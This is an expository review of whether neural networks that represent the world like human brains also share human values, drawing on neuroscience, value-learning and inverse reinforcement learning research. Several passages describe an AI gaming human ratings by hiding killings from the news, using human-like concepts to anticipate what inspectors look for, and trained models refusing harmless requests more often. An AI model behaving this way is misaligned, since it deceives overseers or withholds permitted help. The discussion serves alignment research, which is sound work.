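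About 60% of the voxels in the cortex changed their tuning. Most of the clearest changes were towards the target, so more of the cortex responded to vehicles when people looked for vehicles. During the search for humans, responses to animals and body parts also became more like responses to humans, and during the search for vehicles, responses to tools and buildings became more like responses to vehicles. The changes were small in early visual areas and larger further forward in the brain. They also appeared in parts of the film with no humans or vehicles, so they were not simply a response to finding the target.

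Other tasks have similar effects. Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, showed people clips of animals and found that which clips produced similar brain activity depended on whether people attended to the animals' behaviour or their species. Zhang and Gallant (2026), in *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, compared people watching films with people driving a virtual taxi. Tuning differed in 42% of the cortex, most strongly in areas that respond to places and areas that direct attention. It differed least in primary visual cortex and in areas that respond to faces, bodies and other people's thoughts. However, the drivers and the film-watchers were different people who saw different things, so this comparison is only exploratory.

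These experiments support the view that goals affect representations. But the effect may reveal only what is relevant to a goal, and the same facts can be relevant to different goals, as with the doctor and the poisoner who both know the lethal dose.

Experiments on choice come closer to showing what a person is trying to bring about. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) point out that a compass is worth more than gold to someone who is lost. They found that regions of prefrontal cortex represented the same items differently depending on how useful each was for the current goal, while sensory cortex did not. They also found a pattern in prefrontal cortex that represented value the same way for every goal. A network could match this pattern and still value different things, much as Gemma's two characters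 shared a preference direction but ranked tasks differently. To tell whether the network valued the same things, a researcher would need to know which items produced the pattern under each goal.

In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, participants saw a set of items and had to choose either the best or the worst. Activity in the brain's value network followed how well the chosen item fitted the instruction, rather than its reward relative to the other items. Suppose someone values a cake at 8 and a cracker at 3. They pick the cake when asked for the better item and the cracker when asked for the worse one. The chosen item's relative reward is +5 in the first case and -5 in the second, but it fits the instruction equally well in both.

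A researcher therefore cannot tell from high activity alone whether the person was trying to get the cake or the cracker. The researcher can find out by changing the instruction and seeing which item the activity is now higher for. A comparison in valuation and prefrontal regions under two opposed tasks is better evidence about goals than a higher score from people who are just watching.

Even then, the similarity may reveal only the goal given in the instructions. The value network also tracked how rewarding the whole set of items was, and in the striatum this signal was in a different place from the goal signal. The participants presumably still liked cake while they were picking crackers. A neural network that matched only the goal signal might follow the same instruction as the person without sharing any of their tastes.

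## Whether shared concepts help a machine learn human values

A machine that represents the world as people do may be easier to teach human values, even though its goals may be entirely different. For example, a robot that has to keep a child safe needs to tell children from dolls before any instruction about children can work. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. This is the best argument that similarity matters, because it does not assume that representations supply motivation. Shared concepts would make a value easier to specify, teach and check, but something else, such as a reward, would make the machine act on it.

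### Pointing to what people care about

Suppose an engineer wants a machine to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties with specifying this goal. First, the engineer may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Second, even an engineer who knows exactly what diamond is may not be able to find it in the machine's model of the world, because the model could predict every camera image correctly without containing anything labelled "diamond". Rewarding the machine when its camera shows diamonds doesn't help, because the machine could put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

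A goal can also stop referring to what its programmers intended when the machine learns something new. *Ontology identification*, a longer treatment of the problem, gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build a machine that can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. They tell it to maximise the amount of diamond. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the machine concludes that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating the results, and it tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. A person would simply redefine carbon as nuclei with six protons, but stating a general rule for doing this is an open problem.

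Human values are harder to locate than diamonds. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe. For example, you may want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. Suppose u(X) is how good the world is by a person's standards, and X includes facts the person will never learn. The person cares about u(X) itself but can act only on an estimate of it, E[u(X)].

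An AI that learns from people's ratings receives only their estimates of how good an outcome is. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news near the bottom, but doesn't notice killings that never made the news. The AI may then learn to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news. Some values also depend on things that don't exist, and it is unclear what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

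If the AI had its own concept of a person being killed, its designers could try to attach the goal to that concept instead of to the pictures. They would still have to find the concept and attach the goal to it.

### Natural abstractions

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a reason to expect that the machine will have the concept. Most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, and the information that does matter there fits in a short summary. To predict what a gas will do to a piston, you need the gas's temperature, pressure and volume but not the position of every molecule. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same ones. The hypothesis is related to the Platonic representation hypothesis but is more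 specific about which concepts systems should share.

Wentworth also proposes that human values take these concepts as inputs. Even if he is right, a machine could share the concepts without sharing the values, just as a thief and a guard can have the same floor plan but different goals.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is far from established. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly alike. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says the literature still has too few worked examples. There is also some evidence that scale alone does not give models human-like concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared language models with people's judgements of which things are alike, and found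 that the width of a model's layers mattered more than its overall size or the amount of training text.

### Reading values from behaviour

An observer can misjudge what someone wants if the two of them have different concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

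Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, makes this mistake because it assumes that Alice knows how the world works. Rane and colleagues infer two things together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the route Alice took, R is what she finds rewarding, and T̃ is where she thinks she can walk. In simulated mazes, the two methods did equally well when the walker understood the shortcuts. In the hardest case, the walker did not understand them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method then inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 people saw the same routes, their inferences were closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

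So a machine that models how people see a situation can infer their values more accurately. But the calculation produces an estimate of what Alice wants, which a café owner could use to give her a better breakfast or to charge her more for it.

### Learning from a few examples

Shared concepts might also reduce the number of examples a machine needs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than like a lorry?" Let ε be the probability that the student's representation would give the opposite answer. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is at most

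C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the student needs about 1.9 answers to learn each bit, and with ε = 0.3 it needs about 8.4. At ε = 0.5 the answers carry no information. At ε = 0.9 the student again needs about 1.9, because it can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that the student needs fewer answers when similarity is very high or very low than when it is moderate.

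Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 vision models matched people, using over 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures were. The most human-like models were best at learning new categories from a few photographs, but the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on photographs chosen to fool vision models. By one measure of similarity, the five most human-like models named 60% of these photographs correctly, the five least human-like 31%, and the five closest to average 10%.

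The least human-like models probably weren't reversing human judgements, though. The analysis measured distance from the average model, not from 50% agreement, so those models may have had good features of another kind. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often "sufficient, but not necessary" for learning from little data. The task was to sort photographs, so the results aren't direct evidence about values, but they do show that quick learning from human examples is poor evidence of a human-like representation.

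Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) directly tested how well a machine learns human values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning agent then chose among ten actions at a time for 1,000 rounds, using only 25 of the 50 actions. Its reward for each choice was the action's average morality rating, with some noise. In a second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

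The agent could not change its representation, which was a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. These tables correlated with the human similarity judgements at between 0.06 and 0.40. In the theoretical version of the task, the agent predicts the ratings of new actions as

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y is the ratings so far, K is the similarities among the actions already rated, and K* is the similarities between those actions and the new ones. An agent that has learned that theft is bad will expect a new action to be bad if its table lists that action as similar to theft.

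More human-like tables led to better choices. On the unseen actions, similarity to people correlated with the average morality of the agent's choices (0.63) and with the number of choices rated below 50 (−0.69). Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other ratings, including honesty, fairness and compassion. A human-like table helped on unseen actions for all of them except difficulty, which they suspect depends too much on the individual.

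In a control experiment, the agent made 38 choices rated immoral while learning with a table based on people's own similarity judgements, compared with 594 with a table based only on the length of the descriptions. When the reward was instead the length of the description, the agent did better during learning with the length table.

This is good evidence that human-like concepts make human values easier to learn. But the ratings y came from people, and the agent pursued them because the experiment rewarded it for doing so. As with the two Pong networks that learned from opposite rewards, an agent rewarded for cruelty could predict its reward just as accurately from the same human-like table.

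### Tests on language models

Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play the game in text. Models more similar to people still tended to earn slightly higher rewards, but the correlation was only 0.1, partly because most models averaged less than one immoral choice. They had presumably learned what the experiment was meant to teach during earlier training.

Chat models seem worse at learning the values of one person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models received 20 examples of an individual's decisions and had to predict that person's other decisions. The examples hardly helped, although a small neural network trained on the same 20 reached 82% accuracy when it had to choose a side. The examples therefore contained useful information, but the language models' rich set of moral concepts was not enough to extract it from a prompt.

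In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (September 2026), Li, Teng and colleagues examined how human-like those concepts are. They sorted crowd-sourced moral judgements of everyday actions into ten categories, in five opposed pairs such as care and harm. In 18 of 23 open-weight models, the average activity for typical acts of care was more similar than opposed to the average activity for typical acts of harm. Models also only partly preserved the difference between a typical harm, such as killing, and a less typical one, such as a slap.

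They then trained four models in two ways on the same 251,334 judgements. One method rewarded the right answers, which raised accuracy on new moral questions to about 69–78% but hardly changed how the models represented the actions. The other ignored the answers and trained the models' internal similarities to match the human categories. This improved answers only slightly but made the models safer. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark from 26% to 15%, whereas training on answers raised it to 38%.

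In these experiments, changing a representation changed what models did, which the brain comparisons have not shown. Part of the improvement in one model was not specific to human categories, since training on shuffled judgements produced about a fifth of it. The Qwen models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The training also probably didn't give the models a new reason to refuse. The ten categories are separate entries in a list, so swapping care with harm, fairness with cheating and so on would leave the similarity between any two actions unchanged. The training target therefore groups harmful acts together without marking them as bad. Before this training, the models already resisted most of the attacks on that benchmark. They most likely improved because they became better at recognising requests they were already inclined to refuse. *Toward Stable Value Alignment*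 (2026) says that representations of values also have to be "reliably coupled to generation".

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, October 2026) used representations to predict the side effects of teaching a model a value. The researchers made copies of four open models, trained each copy on one of 49 values drawn from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models, and measured how far the copy's choices shifted on 66 values. If a model favored a value in 60% of conflicts before training and 80% afterwards, the shift was (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

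Values that produced similar activity in a model tended to shift together (a correlation of 0.45 for the best methods). Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted which values shifted together (0.05), so developers can't assume that values that sound alike will do so. The map of which values are alike was much the same across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. This could help developers check a list of values before training on it. However, the study did not compare these maps with one from people, and a model followed a value because of its training, not because of the map.

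### Cooperation between similar models

If shared concepts help with teaching, they should also help two systems work together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested this in June 2026 with all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. They measured how similarly the two models represented the same texts, then had them play four games:

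- In the word game, one model gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word.
- In the public goods game, each could pay into a shared pot, which grew by 30% and was split equally.
- In divide-a-dollar, each named a share of a dollar, and both got nothing if the shares came to more than a dollar.
- In the Keynesian beauty contest, each tried to name two-thirds of the average of both numbers.

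More similar pairs did better in all four tasks. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses in the word game than the least similar pairs. The effect was smallest in the beauty contest, where two perfect reasoners would always choose zero.

Similar models might do well just because they make the same moves. Potter and colleagues therefore controlled for the gap between the two players' choices in the three games with numerical choices. Similarity still predicted results in the public goods game and divide-a-dollar, but in the beauty contest its effect was no longer significant (p = 0.178) and the gap in choices explained the scores. Across the games, similarity also predicted results after controlling for differences in general ability and size, and for whether the models were identical, came from the same family or split text into the same tokens.

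The public goods game comes closest to testing motivation. Each dollar a player pays in returns only 65 cents to that player and gives 65 cents to the partner, so paying in is a sacrifice. But the control for behaviour measures only the gap between the two players' contributions, which is zero whether both pay in everything or both pay in nothing. Shared training data, which the study could not measure, might have produced both similar representations and similar bargaining habits. The link was strongest in the models' early layers, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that a shared grasp of words and meanings matters most. That shared grasp would help two models understand each other whatever their goals. The study also included no human partners.

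### Exploitation and unfamiliar cases

A system that does not share human values can still use the same understanding of them. The AI that ranks possible worlds by their pictures is dangerous partly because it has learned what people notice. Better concepts would let it distinguish a world where killings are hidden from one where there are none, which it would need to do whether it was trying to prevent killings or to hide them better. Human-like concepts should also make a machine easier to inspect, because researchers would know what to look for, but they could equally help the machine predict what researchers will look for.

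Concepts that agree on ordinary cases may also differ on strange ones. In the vision study, similarity to people predicted learning less well for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs, and least well for handwritten digits. The results from Li and colleagues are more encouraging, since their models resisted harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises. But people can still recognise a disguised request as harmful, so this doesn't show how the models would handle cases where people themselves have no settled answer.

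*Ontology identification* compares two such cases. A machine that has learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts towards its diamonds. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some of the abilities that make us care about persons but lack others, such as complex language. Knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain doesn't settle how much its interests should count, so a machine could share our concept of a person in every familiar case and still apply it differently in unfamiliar ones.

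## How convergence in motivation could be measured

To find out whether a network and a person have the same motivations, a researcher would have to offer both the same choices, with something at stake, and compare their choices and the internal activity that produced them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although several studies have carried out parts of one.

### Why comparable measurements are scarce

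One obstacle is that some brain regions involved in motivation are hard to record. The ventral striatum is small and lies deep in the brain, and the orbitofrontal cortex sits just above the air-filled sinuses, which distort an fMRI scanner's magnetic field and weaken the signal. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) compares five common recording methods, of which only fMRI covers the whole brain. The cheap, portable ones are EEG, which records from the cortex through electrodes on the scalp, and fNIRS, which shines light through the skull and reaches only the surface of the cortex.

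Most of the recordings that researchers compare with networks come from people who were listening, reading or looking at pictures, but some come from people making choices. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) used fMRI data from a two-step task, in which a person's first choice leads, partly by luck, to a second choice that may earn a reward. Groups of features from a language model predicted brain activity in ten people with an average correlation of 0.355. Two sets of more ordinary language features reached 0.344 and 0.341, and the older model BERT reached 0.339. These differences are small, and most of the score could come from keeping track of the task, so we can learn little about valuation from it.

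*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a matched comparison. Thirty-two people learned unfamiliar video games in a scanner, and eight large reasoning models learned the same games from text. The models predicted people's brain activity about ten times better than reward-trained agents did. But further tests showed that the match came from how the models represented the current state of the game, not from their planning or reasoning. Each game's rules also defined winning, so the study could not show whether people and models would have chosen the same goal for themselves.

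Finally, researchers have not agreed on which part of a network to compare with the brain's valuation regions. A deep Q-network outputs a value for each action, but a language model has several candidates, including its estimate of success, its emotion vectors and the direction that changed Gemma's choice of tasks. To decide between them, researchers need to know what the model chooses, so the measurement should start with its behaviour.

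### Choices with real consequences

An experiment by Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, shows how to give people's choices real consequences. The 43 participants chose between slot machines that paid out food. They knew that at the end the researchers would pick one of their choices at random, give them a food from that machine and ask them to eat it, so they had reason to treat every choice as real.

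A matched experiment needs outcomes that could motivate both a person and a network. Food would not work because a network does not eat, but what happens to somebody else could. Suppose the chooser is selling a used car and can either mention a fault or keep quiet and earn more. By being honest, a person gives up part of their fee, while a network gives up something its training has led it to pursue, such as points.

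Pounds can't be converted into points, but the researcher can increase the amount each seller loses by being honest and compare the order in which the person and the network stop mentioning faults. A person might stop mentioning a scratched door when doing so costs £2, and faulty brakes only when doing so costs £50. If the network stops when it would lose 3 points for the door and 40 for the brakes, it ranks the two faults in the same order.

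The choices also need to have their stated effects. If a model picks a dull task over an interesting one, it should then have to do the dull task. Most preference studies on language models have not required this.

### A utility for each system

The researcher next fits a utility u to each system's choices, using the logistic choice formula:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here β measures how consistently the system picks the option with the higher utility. If x's utility is 2 units higher than y's, the system chooses x about 88% of the time when β is 1, about 73% when β is 0.5, and 50% when β is 0.

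Occasional inconsistency is useful because a system that always chose x would reveal only that it prefers x, whereas one that chooses x 88% of the time also reveals how strongly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, given unlimited data, noisy comparisons between sequences of events can reveal more about the reward behind them than perfectly consistent ones. But the proof assumes that errors follow the formula exactly, and people's errors may not, so the researcher should fit the utilities to some of the choices and check whether they predict the rest.

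Doubling every utility and halving β gives the same probabilities, so the size of a person's utilities can't be compared directly with the size of a network's. We can still compare the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility, such as whether the gap between honesty and silence is five times as large for brakes as for a scratched door.

### Separating value from salience, difficulty and confidence

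After fitting the utilities, the researcher can look for activity that tracks them in the person's valuation regions and in the network's layers. The main danger is mistaking salience for value. A large loss attracts as much attention as a large gain, although people want the gain and dread the loss.

Yan, Su and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in the orbitofrontal cortex in *Multivariate Neural Representations of Value during Reward Anticipation and Consummation*. Their participants saw how much money they could win or lose, pressed a button when a target appeared, and then learned the result. They responded faster and felt more excited when the amount was larger, for both wins and losses.

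An ordinary analysis, which averages activity over neighbouring voxels, found no orbitofrontal response to any of this. RSA found that once participants had learned the result, the patterns of activity reflected the amount of money and whether the round was about winning or losing, but not whether it had turned out well or badly for them. Before participants pressed the button, the patterns tended to reflect only the amount, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

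Pattern analysis can detect information in a valuation region that averaging misses, but that information may be about the size of the stakes. A network with a feature for large sums of money could match these patterns whether it sought the money or avoided it.

An experiment can separate value from salience by including both gains and losses:

| Outcome | Value | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| win £10 | +10 | 10 |
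| win £1 | +1 | 1 |
| lose £1 | −1 | 1 |
| lose £10 | −10 | 10 |

Value and salience are identical in the two rows about winning but uncorrelated across all four rows, so activity that tracks one will not track the other by accident.

Difficulty and confidence need similar treatment. A choice between two wonderful holidays involves high value, but it is difficult, and people may not feel confident about their answer. A choice between a dull holiday and a terrible one involves low value but is easy. If the experiment includes both kinds, the researcher can fit

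activity = b₀ + b₁u + b₂|u| + b₃d + b₄c

where u is the utility of the chosen option, measured from an outcome in which nothing happens, |u| is its salience, d is the difficulty of the choice and c is the chooser's confidence. Only b₁ is evidence of a value signal. Confidence is an important control because, as Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, point out, researchers have linked the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to confidence as well as to value. For a language model, the probability it gives to its own answer could serve as c.

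### Whose value the signal tracks

A signal can pass all these tests and still track what somebody else wants. In the slot-machine experiment, participants mostly watched two other players, one who shared their tastes in food and one with opposite tastes. They knew both players' tastes but never saw which foods the machines dispensed. To choose well for themselves, they had to infer each machine's likely contents from which player kept choosing it.

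Collette and colleagues treat this as inverse reinforcement learning. Participants chose their own best machine about equally often after watching either player. A model that inferred the machines' contents also explained participants' choices better than models that copied or reversed the player's choices.

As participants watched, activity in their dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose with the chosen machine's value to the player, even when the player had opposite tastes. Collette and colleagues found no region that tracked the machine's value to the participant. A network that matched this activity would resemble someone who understands another person's tastes and uses that knowledge to get a different food.

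A matched experiment should include choices in which the chooser's interests conflict with another person's. The researcher should also set the sign of each signal by its effect on choice, so that a higher value always makes the system more likely to choose the option. Otherwise, a comparison by RSA or an encoding model would not distinguish liking from disliking.

### Changing the context and the signal

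Agreement in one setting could come from a habit that happens to work there. Researchers should therefore repeat the choices with different wording, stakes and roles, and include cases where the usual answer no longer leads to the usual outcome. If a network mentions faulty brakes only when the customer asks about safety, it may have learned to answer questions about safety without caring about the customer.

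Changing the signal tests whether the system uses it. In a network, the researcher can add to the signal for one option and see whether choices shift by the predicted amount. If β is 1 and two options are equally good, raising the utility of one by 1 should increase the chance of choosing it from 50% to 73%. Removing the signal should make choices less consistent. In Gemma, adding the preference direction changed choices but removing it had little effect, so the direction would pass only half of this test.

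Value signals are harder to change in people. Cortese and colleagues used a form of neurofeedback, rewarding participants when a scanner detected a particular pattern in their visual cortex. The pattern represented one feature of a learning task, and rewarding it made people more likely to base their later decisions on the features that mattered. This shows that giving value to a representation can change how people use it. But the experiment is only a partial counterpart of steering a network, because it changed the value of a visual feature rather than directly altering activity in a valuation region.

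### A ceiling from other people

People disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a network to agree with everyone. A fair ceiling is how well one person's choices match those of other people. For 50 two-way choices, one possible score is

score = (a − 25) / (h − 25)

where a is the number of choices on which the network agrees with the majority of people, and h is the average number on which one person agrees with the majority of the others. Tossing a coin would give 25 on average. A score of 1 means that the network agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, and a negative score means that it tends to choose what they reject.

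The value signals need their own ceiling, and a method from vision research comes close to providing one. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) set out to compare only the part of two systems' activity that is useful for a decision. To compare how a monkey and a network tell boats from cars, they find the direction in each system's activity that best separates boats from cars. Each picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how boat-like or car-like the picture is for that system. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables within each category. Two systems that both tell boats from cars therefore score well only if the boats that are most car-like for one are also most car-like for the other.

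Noise lowers this correlation, so Qian and colleagues split the neurons or units of each system into two halves and calculate

ρ = r_cross / r_self

The corrected correlation is the average correlation between halves of different systems divided by the average correlation between halves of the same system. Both averages are geometric means. If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.5.

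The recordings came from two macaques that looked at 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. The monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other but at only 0.29, on average, with those of 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that were better at naming objects matched the monkeys less well (accuracy and match correlated at −0.70). Thirteen networks trained on larger or more varied datasets averaged only 0.24. Yamins and colleagues had found the opposite trend when they used regression to predict monkey recordings, so the direction of the trend can depend on whether a measure covers everything a regression can use or only what bears on a decision.

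The results come from two monkeys that viewed pictures without making decisions. The method also uses the direction that best separates the categories, which may not be the direction the monkey uses. Researchers would have to change the method before applying it to motivation. If people labelled the outcomes as good or bad, a network that pursued the bad ones could still separate the two groups and get a high score. The labels should instead come from each system's own choices. The direction would then point towards the outcomes that system picks, and two systems with opposite preferences would get a negative correlation.

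### The control with the opposite reward

The most important control is a network with the same representation and the opposite reward. A researcher could make one by freezing a language model's weights and training two small readouts on its activity, one rewarded for choosing outcomes that people favour and the other for choosing outcomes that people try to prevent. Any measure that gives both readouts the same score is measuring the representation they share rather than their motivation.

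In this invented example, networks A and B share the same frozen language model and face 50 choices like the one about the used car. On average, a human participant agrees with the majority of the other participants on 46 of them.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| brain score in language cortex | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| accuracy of a regression that predicts people's utilities from the shared activity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
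| choices that agree with people's | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| score relative to the human ceiling | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| correlation between the network's value signal and people's | 0.70 | −0.70 |

The first two rows would be the same no matter how the researcher had trained the readouts. The difference appears only in the choices and in value signals whose direction is determined from the choices.

B is not choosing at random, because coin tosses would give an average of 25 agreements, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and B has only 5. Reversing all of B's answers would give 45 agreements, as many as A has. B's choices therefore contain as much information about what people want as A's do, and a company could build an accurate predictor of human preferences from a network that works against those preferences.

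A's five disagreements might include the faulty brakes, and its 45 agreements might be about scratched doors, so the researcher should also weight each choice by how much it matters to people. The researcher could then make the option that people favour more expensive. If people mostly stuck to it but A's agreement with them fell from 45 to 27, A would have shared their choices only when those choices cost little, which falls short of shared motivation.

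### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited data on choices would not identify a single reward function. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper, describes a whole family of rewards that lead to the same best behaviour. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential-based shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

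R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a woman walks from her home to the street and then to a café. Under R, she gets 10 for reaching the café and nothing for reaching the street. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 for the street and 0 for her home and the café. Under R′, she gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching the street and 10 − 5 = 5 for reaching the café. From her home, the walk is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under R′.

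She goes to the café under either reward, although R′ makes it look as if she enjoys the street for its own sake. She gains nothing by walking in and out of her front door, because she loses 5 when she goes home again, and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The paper proves that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change that is sure to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

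This matters little for comparing dispositions, because the same actions are best under R and R′ in every state, but it matters more for comparing value signals. Once she is in the street, her expected future reward is 10 under R and 5 under R′, so two systems with identical behaviour could have different value signals for the same state. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing how much better one action is than another in the same state, which cancels out Φ(s). Cross and colleagues did this for their Atari players.

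Other ambiguities appear only when circumstances change. For example, two customers might use a drinks machine that gives tea or coffee at random. One values tea at 10 and coffee at 0, and the other values tea at 0 and coffee at 10. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average to both, so they behave the same way until the machine runs out of coffee. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a method learns only the average reward of each action, its data place no limit on the average reward of any action whose consequences have changed.

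Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper problem. They separate an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Now define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward as its negative:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

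A rational agent with reward R acts exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R. A chess player who wins every game might want to win and be good at it, or want to lose and be consistently bad at losing. Observing the player in more games or other environments can't distinguish these explanations, because they make the same predictions everywhere.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its preferences. Suppose a program describes the agent with a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into actions. A few extra symbols change it into a program for −p and −R, which predicts the same behaviour from opposite preferences, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the true one, such as that the agent cares about nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that it is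 rewarded for whatever it happens to do. A realistic account of a person has to specify hundreds of biases, including how strong each one is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. People agree fairly well about one another's preferences, presumably because they share such assumptions.

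Arguably, an agent that always acts against −R wants R, and calling it anti-rational adds nothing. This seems right for the chess player but is less convincing for a smoker who says they want to quit, since someone who wants to smoke and someone who keeps failing to stop could smoke the same cigarettes. In the example of the two networks, if people make some of their 50 choices by mistake, a network could match 45 of them by copying the mistakes, and it would then share people's weaknesses instead of their goals.

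### Data that narrow the options

Different kinds of evidence rule out different rewards. Changing the environment separates the tea drinker from the coffee drinker. Choices between gambles show how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking cannot do. Skalse and colleagues showed that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out rewards that the other allows. They also found that most common sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so changing the environment may be more useful than collecting more of the same data. *Learning from Failures* (2025) proposes treating failures as extra constraints on the inferred reward, instead of giving every comparison equal weight.

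More data will not correct a wrong assumption about how the agent chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how far an agent's real behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. To test such assumptions in people, a researcher could let participants revise their choices after thinking about them. If someone reverses a choice once they understand its consequences, the first choice was more likely a mistake than a preference.

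Motivations inferred from a network's behaviour are easier to check than a person's, because developers know how they trained the network. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) rewarded two small language models for avoiding toxic language, then tried to recover the reward from the models' answers. Their method compares each model's answers from before and after this training and looks for a reward that favours the later ones. The recovered rewards predicted human judgements of toxicity with up to 85% accuracy, although more than one reward could explain the same answers. Researchers studying a person have no copy of that person from before they acquired their values, and no record of the true reward to check the result against.

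Brain recordings might help to distinguish a smoker who wants to smoke from one who tries to stop but fails. But a strong response in the striatum to a cigarette would be consistent with either case, so researchers first have to decide which activity counts as wanting. That decision is a normative assumption, and researchers still have to make it even if recordings can support it.

### Training models on valuation signals

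Donoso proposes going further and using the brain's valuation signals to train AI models. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", people would rate a model's answers, as they already do in post-training, and wear a recording device or lie in a scanner while they do it. Training would then maximise

J = E[r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

This is the InstructGPT formula with its optional next-word term removed and a new term, B, added. B is a number taken from activity in regions such as the ventral striatum or ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and α is its weight. Since nobody could scan people reading every answer, a second model would learn to predict B for new answers.

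The argument for training on valuation signals is that ratings capture only part of what people value, and brain activity might also reveal doubt, effort or a preference that the rater would not express. Donoso's paper is theoretical, and Donoso rates the available research on using these signals for training as "low", compared with "medium" for perception. Donoso also says it is not yet known how much brain data the method would need or whether it would work at scale.

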